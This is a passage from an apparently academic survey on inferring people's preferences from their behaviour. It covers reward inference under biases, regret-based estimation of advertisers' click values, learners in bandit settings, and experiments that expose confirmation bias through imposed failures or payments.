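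People also often agree about each other's mistakes. Most would say that a student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline misjudged how long it would take and did not want to be late. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that there is such agreement, but argue that it must come from shared assumptions that people did not learn from observation alone. They call the assumptions normative because these concern which behaviour is reasonable and which goals are plausible.

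Looking inside the person's head would not remove the need for assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that his cards are better. Reading the steps of her reasoning might make one explanation look clearly right, but an observer would first have to decide which parts of her brain represent cards, confidence and winning.

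These replies limit the theorem's practical importance without refuting it. The theorem rules out inferring goals from behaviour only when we assume nothing about the planner. Few people would reject the weak assumption that people are usually trying to get what they want. It is harder to say whether assumptions this weak are enough to tell a preference from a bias.

### Temptation or preference

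Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer preferences and biases together by allowing only a few kinds of bias. In their model, people may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that utility d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

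In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. Her route makes sense if she preferred the café but failed to foresee the temptation. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that does not pass the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Evans and colleagues calculate the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the route.

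In Evans and colleagues' last test, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Their model gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, while a model without hyperbolic discounting leads to the conclusion that the person prefers doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues see this as agreement with their model, but with so few people, the true share could be from about 40% to 68%.

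The 59% also depends on the prior, and rises if the observer starts out thinking that very noisy choices are less likely. Evans and colleagues define the person's preference as utility before any discounting, which assumes that giving in to the doughnuts is a mistake. Someone could instead describe the same person as wanting the café from a distance and doughnuts up close. Comparing the model with people's judgements can't show which description is right, since people may make the same assumption. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs a standard other than human judgement.

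### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner without listing possible biases. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and produce a policy. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the environments or that the person is close to optimal.

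If the rewards are known in some environments, the researchers first train the network on the person's behaviour there to learn how the person plans. They then search for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the other environments. If no rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

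Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned perfectly, and three were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other two were open to temptation. One failed to foresee it and gave in, while the other foresaw it and took a longer route to avoid it. Each of the six had one version without noise and one that chose by the softmax rule. The table shows the share of the possible reward that someone would get by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, averaged over the six people in each group.

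| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starts near optimal and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Same, without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assumes nearly optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the biases helps much less than replacing an exact calculation with a network hurts. This is true for people whose choices have no noise, where the exact calculation did better even though it ignored their biases. When choices were noisy, both learning methods did far better than the exact calculation. But a method that assumed softmax choice did about as well as the second learning method. Much of the gain therefore came from allowing for noise rather than from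 learning the particular bias.

The row without the near-optimal start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. With the perfect planner, this version predicted 72% of actions on new maps, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal, yet its inferred rewards were almost useless.

The assumption that people plan the same way across environments held by design in these simulations. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption for real people, who may have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone may plan journeys well but be bad at estimating how long a paper will take.

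### Assuming the wrong bias

Researchers more often assume a simple decision rule and hope it is close enough. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random error. Wrongly assuming softmax choice could lead to worse estimates of these people's rewards than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they haven't noticed a large one further away. An observer who assumes foresight will conclude that the large reward isn't worth much to this person.

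If the observer knows the bias, however, irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of rewards that the observer initially considered equally likely. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever the rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road, but only if speed mattered enough to them.

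| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the observer gives to the true rewards |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knew the type of bias often inferred goals much better than one who assumed softmax choice, even when the first observer was wrong about the bias's strength. This is encouraging because psychologists know more about which biases people have than about how strong each bias is in a given person.

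### How much a small error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions can vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, which is unlikely to occur by accident.

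They also give a condition that prevents this. Let θ be the reward, written as one or more numbers. The condition requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount c. Then, on average,

(error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones at the true reward.

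With unlimited data, no model can fit better on average than the true one, and the assumed model at the true reward fits worse than it by exactly D. Changing θ from the true reward can therefore improve the assumed model's fit by at most D. Because of the curvature, the true reward fits worse than the best-fitting one by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them, so that squared distance is at most 2D/c.

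The bound is useful only if c is not too small. The error in θ is at most about 0.14 if D is 0.01 and c is 1, but it could be as large as 1.4 if c is 0.01. A small c means that behaviour hardly depends on the reward, as with the weakly identified parameters in earlier sections. The condition can also fail entirely, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it does.

In their simulations, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. They also used data from ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft and tended to misjudge gravity. They trained a program to imitate these people, then inferred the position of the landing pad using models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation. Better models again gave better estimates. But each intermediate model was a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation, so the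 test covered only one kind of model error.

### Which wrong assumptions are safe

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call an assumed decision rule robust to a mistake if an observer who makes that mistake, given unlimited data, is still guaranteed to infer a reward equivalent to the true one. They consider two meanings of "equivalent": the two rewards recommend the same best behaviour, or they rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

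An observer who assumes softmax choice will correctly identify the best behaviour as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. This covers many kinds of carelessness, but not someone who prefers the café but usually ends up with doughnuts. To rank all behaviours correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the choice sensitivity β. An observer who assumes that the person always acts optimally has no such guarantee, whatever the mistake. Under every standard decision rule, inference can fail if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, because the rewards that fit the behaviour may then differ from the true ones by shaping terms that no longer cancel.

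These guarantees require the inferred reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider rewards that are approximately equivalent. They prove that a decision rule is robust to every small error in predicted behaviour only if rewards that rank behaviours very differently always produce clearly different behaviour. None of the standard rules meets this condition.

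In the two-button task with β = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it at 0.01 less chooses it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' result, because they measure the error in the reward itself, which is only 0.02 here. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, including those of people who are nearly indifferent. For someone who chooses A 90% of the time, an error of half a percentage point would not reverse the ranking.

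### Decisions under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show how much an observer can learn by assuming an optimal decision-maker. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a cost of c, and failing to treat a heart attack has a cost of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected cost of treating is c(1 − q) and the expected cost of not treating is (1 − c)q. The doctor should therefore treat the patient when

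q ≥ c

If every diagnosis is certain, all doctors make the same decisions whatever their c, so an observer learns nothing about how they weigh the two errors. When diagnoses are uncertain, the observer can infer c, which is the risk at which a doctor starts to treat. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 70 decisions are enough to estimate c to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

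This precision depends on the doctor judging the risks correctly. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% may think that missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. Or the doctor may think it only three times as bad, but mistake a 10% risk for 25%. As with the husband's bets, we can't separate belief from utility using the decisions alone.

Laidlaw and Russell partly relax the assumption of optimality. The doctor may consider only some of the possible rules, for example by ignoring a test result, but must choose the best of those. If the observer knows which rules the doctor considers, the observer can still infer c from uncertain cases. If not, the observer can still infer c under further conditions on how the possible sets of rules relate to each other. This relaxed assumption covers a doctor who overlooks evidence, but not one who considers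 a better rule and follows a worse one.

### Varying rationality from one judgement to the next

Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a reward function to their choices with the softmax rule. They usually use the same β for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead lower β when a choice looks biased. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and then

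β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated choices that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β of 1, and 67.6% when β varied.

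Because β is never negative, the method can give a suspicious choice less weight but can't treat it as evidence for the other answer. If three out of four choices favour the biased answer, the fitted reward will favour the right one only if β is more than three times as high for the sound choice as for each biased one. The method therefore discards information that an observer with a full model of the bias could use, as Chan and colleagues did with the short-sighted driver.

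The judge also has to recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of right answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used some questions with known answers to correct the judge and to choose k and θ, much as Shah and colleagues used environments with known rewards. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. That risk is small when the question has a right answer, as most of these did, but greater for matters of taste, where the judge might mistake an unusual preference for a bias.

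## Watching a person who is still learning

In the learning tasks of earlier sections, researchers recorded every reward, so they could retrace how each person's values changed. Outside the laboratory, an observer often sees only the actions. A search engine records what an advertiser bids but not what a click earns the advertiser, and a streaming service records what someone watches but not how much they enjoy it. If the person is still learning which option is best, their early choices can also be a poor guide to what they want.

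The observer could assume a particular learning rule, but the wrong rule would bias the estimate of utility. The observer could instead assume only that the person learns reasonably well, by whatever method.

### Regret and the value of a click

Search engines auction the advertising positions on their results pages. Advertisers bid an amount per click, higher bids generally win better positions, and advertisers pay only when someone clicks. An advertiser's utility over any period is the number of clicks times v, the value of a click to that advertiser, minus what the clicks cost.

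Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, estimate v by assuming that advertisers have little regret. Regret is the average utility an advertiser would have earned from the best fixed bid, chosen with hindsight, minus the average utility it actually earned. Many learning methods bring regret towards zero over time. Bidders in equilibrium also have no regret, so this assumption is weaker than the usual one that bidders have reached an equilibrium.

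Suppose an advertiser kept changing its bid, and the search engine works out what two fixed bids would have brought instead.

| | Clicks a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 10 | $10 |
| Higher fixed bid | 14 | $18 |
| Lower fixed bid | 6 | $4 |

The higher bid would have brought 4 more clicks for $8 more, and the lower bid would have lost 4 clicks and saved $6. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε dollars a day, then

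4v ≤ 8 + ε

4v ≥ 6 − ε

With ε = 0, a click is worth between $1.50 and $2 to the advertiser. If the advertiser may have lost up to $1 a day through poor bidding, the range widens to $1.25–$2.25. Each further alternative bid adds a similar condition, and together these conditions determine all pairs of v and ε that fit the bids.

Some bids fit no value unless we allow for some regret. If the same 10 clicks had cost $12, no value would fit with a regret below $1 a day, and only a value of $1.75 would fit with a regret of exactly $1.

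Different combinations of what a click is worth and how badly the advertiser bids can therefore explain the same bids. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value per click that implies the least regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. This assumes the advertiser is as competent as the bids allow.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on the search engine Bing whose bids changed often. In a typical account, about 30% of the advertisements had practically no regret, and the rest had regrets spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Average bids were about 60% of the estimated value of a click. They suggest that the advertisers with high regret were still learning, but the true values were unknown, so they could not check the estimates.

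### A test with known values

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the regret method on 120 people, each assigned a value of 21 to 45 coins per click. Each group of five took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Some groups played under a payment rule that makes it best to bid one's true value, so economists would normally estimate that value by the average bid. For these groups, the regret method and the average bid both had a typical error of 23.4%. Under the payment rule that search engines commonly use, the typical error was 25.5% for the regret method and 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium-based methods.

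The method worked much better for some players than for others. In the second half of the session, players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Losses that large after 750 auctions are hard to explain as a brief learning phase. The low-value players bid too much, and under the common payment rule the method estimated their value at 137% of the true figure on average.

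Players with a low value earn the most by accepting the worst positions, and Nisan and Noti suggest that they found this frustrating and kept trying to win. We can't tell from the bids whether these players got carried away or enjoyed winning. If they got carried away, the method wrongly attributed a bidding error to utility, but if they enjoyed winning, the assigned values left out part of their utility and the higher estimate is partly right.

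In a later paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) average over all possible values instead of choosing the one with the least regret. Each value gets a weight of exp(−λ × regret), so λ has much the same role as choice sensitivity. They tested this on the Bonn games. In one of these, a player earns 10 points if both players choose X. Nisan and Noti treated that payoff as unknown and estimated it from a session in which players in that role chose X only 11% of the time. The whole number with the least regret was 13, at 0.12 points a round. Regret rose slowly below 13 and steeply above it, to 0.33 at a payoff of 10 and 1.47 at a payoff of 16, so the weighted average was lower, at about 10.2.

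Averaging reduced the mean error from 2.84 points to 2.04 across 108 sessions of these games, and from 6.3 coins to 3.9 in the advertising experiment under the common payment rule.

### Predicting the next bid

An observer who knows what a click is worth still can't predict the next bid without knowing how the advertiser learns. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, therefore estimated the two in turn. They first estimated the value of a click from regret, then fitted the rule

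next bid = current bid + η × (slope of utility at the current bid)

The step size η is like a learning rate. Its estimate depends on the estimated value of a click, because a higher value makes the slope steeper for any advertiser who could buy more clicks.

They tested this on two weeks of bids by thousands of Bing advertisers. In one test, they fitted the rule to night-time bids and used it to predict bids on days when the same advertisers bid significantly more. The average error was 16.5%, compared with 19.1% for the best method that used only past bids.

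Noti and Syrgkanis then let utility also depend on how visible the advertisement was. Under ordinary conditions, this reduced the median error from 9.3% to 7.8%. Advertisers may therefore care about their advertisements being seen as well as clicked. If so, an estimate that counts only profit from clicks will get the value of a click wrong. The two extra parameters might also have captured bidding habits.

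### What a learner's choices can reveal

In these auctions, the search engine knows everything about the advertiser's utility except the value of a click, and the prices supply a scale in dollars. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer without these advantages. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with fixed rewards between 0 and 1 and sees each reward, but the observer sees only the choices.

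Suppose the observer knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can guess that the best option is the one the learner chose last. Each guess is as good as the learner's previous choice, so the observer's total loss is at most the learner's total regret, plus 1 for the first guess. The observer's average loss therefore also shrinks towards zero.

But the observer can't learn how much better the best option is, however long they watch. Suppose the learner presses A every time. This fits a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, but also 0.5 for each, since the learner has no regret in either case. The safest guess is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which is wrong by 0.25 for each option in both cases.

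The observer can do better by assuming more about how the person learns. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies learners who follow an upper-confidence rule, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward, with larger bonuses for options the learner has tried less. Such a learner returns to a worse option when that option's bonus makes up for its lower average, so the observer can infer the difference in reward from how often the learner returns.

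*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) shows that the observer need not know the learner's exact rule. If the rule belongs to a broad family with some randomness, an observer who can estimate the learner's choice probabilities can work out how much better the learner thinks one option is than another, though the learner may be wrong.

### Learners who follow the softmax rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who follows the softmax rule with a known β and whose estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option so far. With two options, the estimated difference in reward is

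(1/β) × log(share of A / share of B)

If β is 2 and the learner has chosen A 73% of the time, A's reward is about 0.5 higher than B's.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works by dividing the error into two parts. The first part is the chance difference between the shares and the learner's average choice probabilities. The second part is the difference between those averages and the choice probabilities of someone who knows the rewards, which arises because the learner's early choices reflected wrong estimates. Both parts shrink towards zero as choices accumulate.

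As in earlier sections, the observer cannot infer the overall level of the rewards from the choices, or separate the rewards' scale from β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore fix the sum of the rewards by convention and assume that the observer knows β.

The method works because a softmax learner keeps making mistakes. Someone with vanishing regret may never try B, but a softmax learner with a fixed β keeps choosing it occasionally, and how often it does so shows how much worse B is. If it rarely chooses B, the estimate is sensitive to small errors. Underestimating a share by half a percentage point changes its logarithm by 0.69 if the true share is 1%, but by only 0.01 if it is 50%. The guarantee also applies only once the learner has tried every option.

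Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions over time, in which the observer recovers each action's value, including its future consequences. They conjecture that, for softmax learners, some method can predict the choice probabilities implied by the true rewards with a total error that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Accurate reward estimates already imply accurate choice probabilities in the long run, so the conjecture mainly concerns how fast the error falls. The researchers also say that such a method would find the best option. Their proof supports a slower rate than they state, but the average loss would still approach zero.

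### A biased learner who looks unbiased

A softmax learner in this model eventually learns the true rewards. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if a person keeps misperceiving outcomes. They have in mind an AI system that tries to infer users' preferences from their actions.

Suppose option A succeeds 80% of the time and option B 40%. The user registers a success as a success 90% of the time and mistakes a failure for a success 30% of the time. The chances that the user registers a success are then

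A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

B: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's actions are indistinguishable from those of an unbiased user whose options succeed 78% and 54% of the time. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they make the first choice with the same probabilities. Each option is as likely to register as a success for one user as for the other, so their beliefs also change in the same way. The same argument applies to each later choice, so any sequence of actions has the same probability for both users.

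In the theorem, users update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose by Thompson sampling: they draw a plausible success rate for each option from their beliefs and pick the option with the highest. But the argument works for any rule that depends only on past choices and registered outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem needed an observer who assumed nothing about the planner, whereas here the observer can't tell the two users apart even when it knows exactly how they learn and choose. In simulations, several classifiers tried to distinguish them from up to 800 choices and did no better than chance.

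How much this matters depends on the observer's purpose. The biased user still tends to prefer A, so an observer who only wants to recommend the better option will be right. But the difference in success rates appears to be 24 percentage points instead of 40. If A has an added drawback as bad as losing 0.3 of a success, A is still the better choice at the true rates, but not at the apparent ones. The apparent ranking reverses if the user is more likely to register a failure as a success than to register a real success as one.

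Apparent bias could also be a matter of taste. If "success" means that critics liked a film, someone who enjoys 90% of the films critics liked and 30% of those critics disliked would make the same choices as the biased user without misperceiving anything.

The result also holds only if the observer does not know the true success rates. An experimenter who knows the rates are 80% and 40% can tell this user from an unbiased one, because an unbiased user would learn to favour A more strongly.

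### Exposing bias by imposing failures

The bias in that example is constant. With confirmation bias, for which earlier sections found moderate evidence in people, the distortion depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, a user always registers successes, but registers a failure as a failure with a probability of at most

C(1 − m)^p

where m is the success rate the user expects, C sets how readily the user notices failures, and p is greater than 1. The more confident the user is, the less likely they are to notice a failure.

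Such a user can become stuck on a worse option. In one simulation, users chose among four options. They initially expected the first to succeed 67% of the time and each of the others 25%, but the first actually succeeded 50% of the time and one of the others 80%. Of 4,000 biased users, 46% became stuck on the 50% option.

To detect this bias, the observer makes one option fail several times in a row and checks whether the user still chooses it. Suppose a user started with no opinion about option A, has seen it succeed four times, and expects it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 imposed failures, an unbiased user expects A to succeed 23% of the time and will probably choose something else. A biased user who registered all 16 as successes expects 95% and will probably choose A again.

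Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures separates the two as reliably as the observer wants, provided the biased user starts out confident enough in the option. In the simulated case with the strongest bias, the theorem guarantees this separation after 260 failures, but far fewer were enough. The table shows how many rounds the test needed to classify 95% of users correctly. In the last column, users chose freely and the observer intervened only when they chose A.

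| Failures the biased user notices at the start | Rounds, user made to choose A | Rounds, user free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 16 | 27 |
| 8% | 18 | 34 |
| 11% | 24 | Not reached in 600 |

Even in the last row, users at first notice only one failure in nine. Most people in the experiments on confirmation bias ignored disappointments far less than this, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether the test would work on real people.

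### When the test fails

Suppose a user sometimes misses successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. Imposing failures cannot expose this bias, because biased and unbiased users both register every imposed failure correctly and so act indistinguishably. Imposing a success might expose it, since the biased user would sometimes miss the success, but Biechy and colleagues analyse only failures.

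The user in the 80% and 40% example mistakes 30% of failures for successes, so imposed failures would affect this user differently from an unbiased one. Biechy and colleagues do not settle which interventions would reliably identify such a bias. Their impossibility theorem covers only constant bias, so it leaves open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

People may also keep choosing a failing option for other reasons. A user who chose A out of habit would seem biased. So would a user who ignored the failures because they suspected the system was malfunctioning, although that user would be right.

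There is also an ethical objection to deceiving people about the results of their own choices. Biechy and colleagues write that "Fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited" and recommend testing only people who have consented, with low stakes and evidence that participants can verify. They also think that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and point out that detecting a bias neither corrects it nor makes the user better off. Much of the burden would fall on unbiased users, who, in the case with the strongest bias, suffered an average of 16 imposed failures when made to choose A and about 10 when free to choose.

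### Paying people instead

An observer can also intervene honestly, by paying people to choose particular options. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can reveal differences in utility for any learner with vanishing regret. Simply raising the payment for option B until the person switches from option A may mislead the observer, because people who are still learning may be responding to earlier payments.

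Zhang and colleagues instead keep adjusting the payments to minimise the person's total reward, while the person learns to maximise it. Over time, the average payments offset the differences in utility. If A is worth 24 cents more than B, the payments for B end up averaging 24 cents more than those for A.

This would supply the scale that is missing when a learner always presses A, but it would not distinguish the biased user from the unbiased one. The biased user's options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the unbiased user's succeed 78% and 54% of the time. If a registered success is worth a dollar and users perceive payments correctly, A is worth 24 cents more than B to both users.
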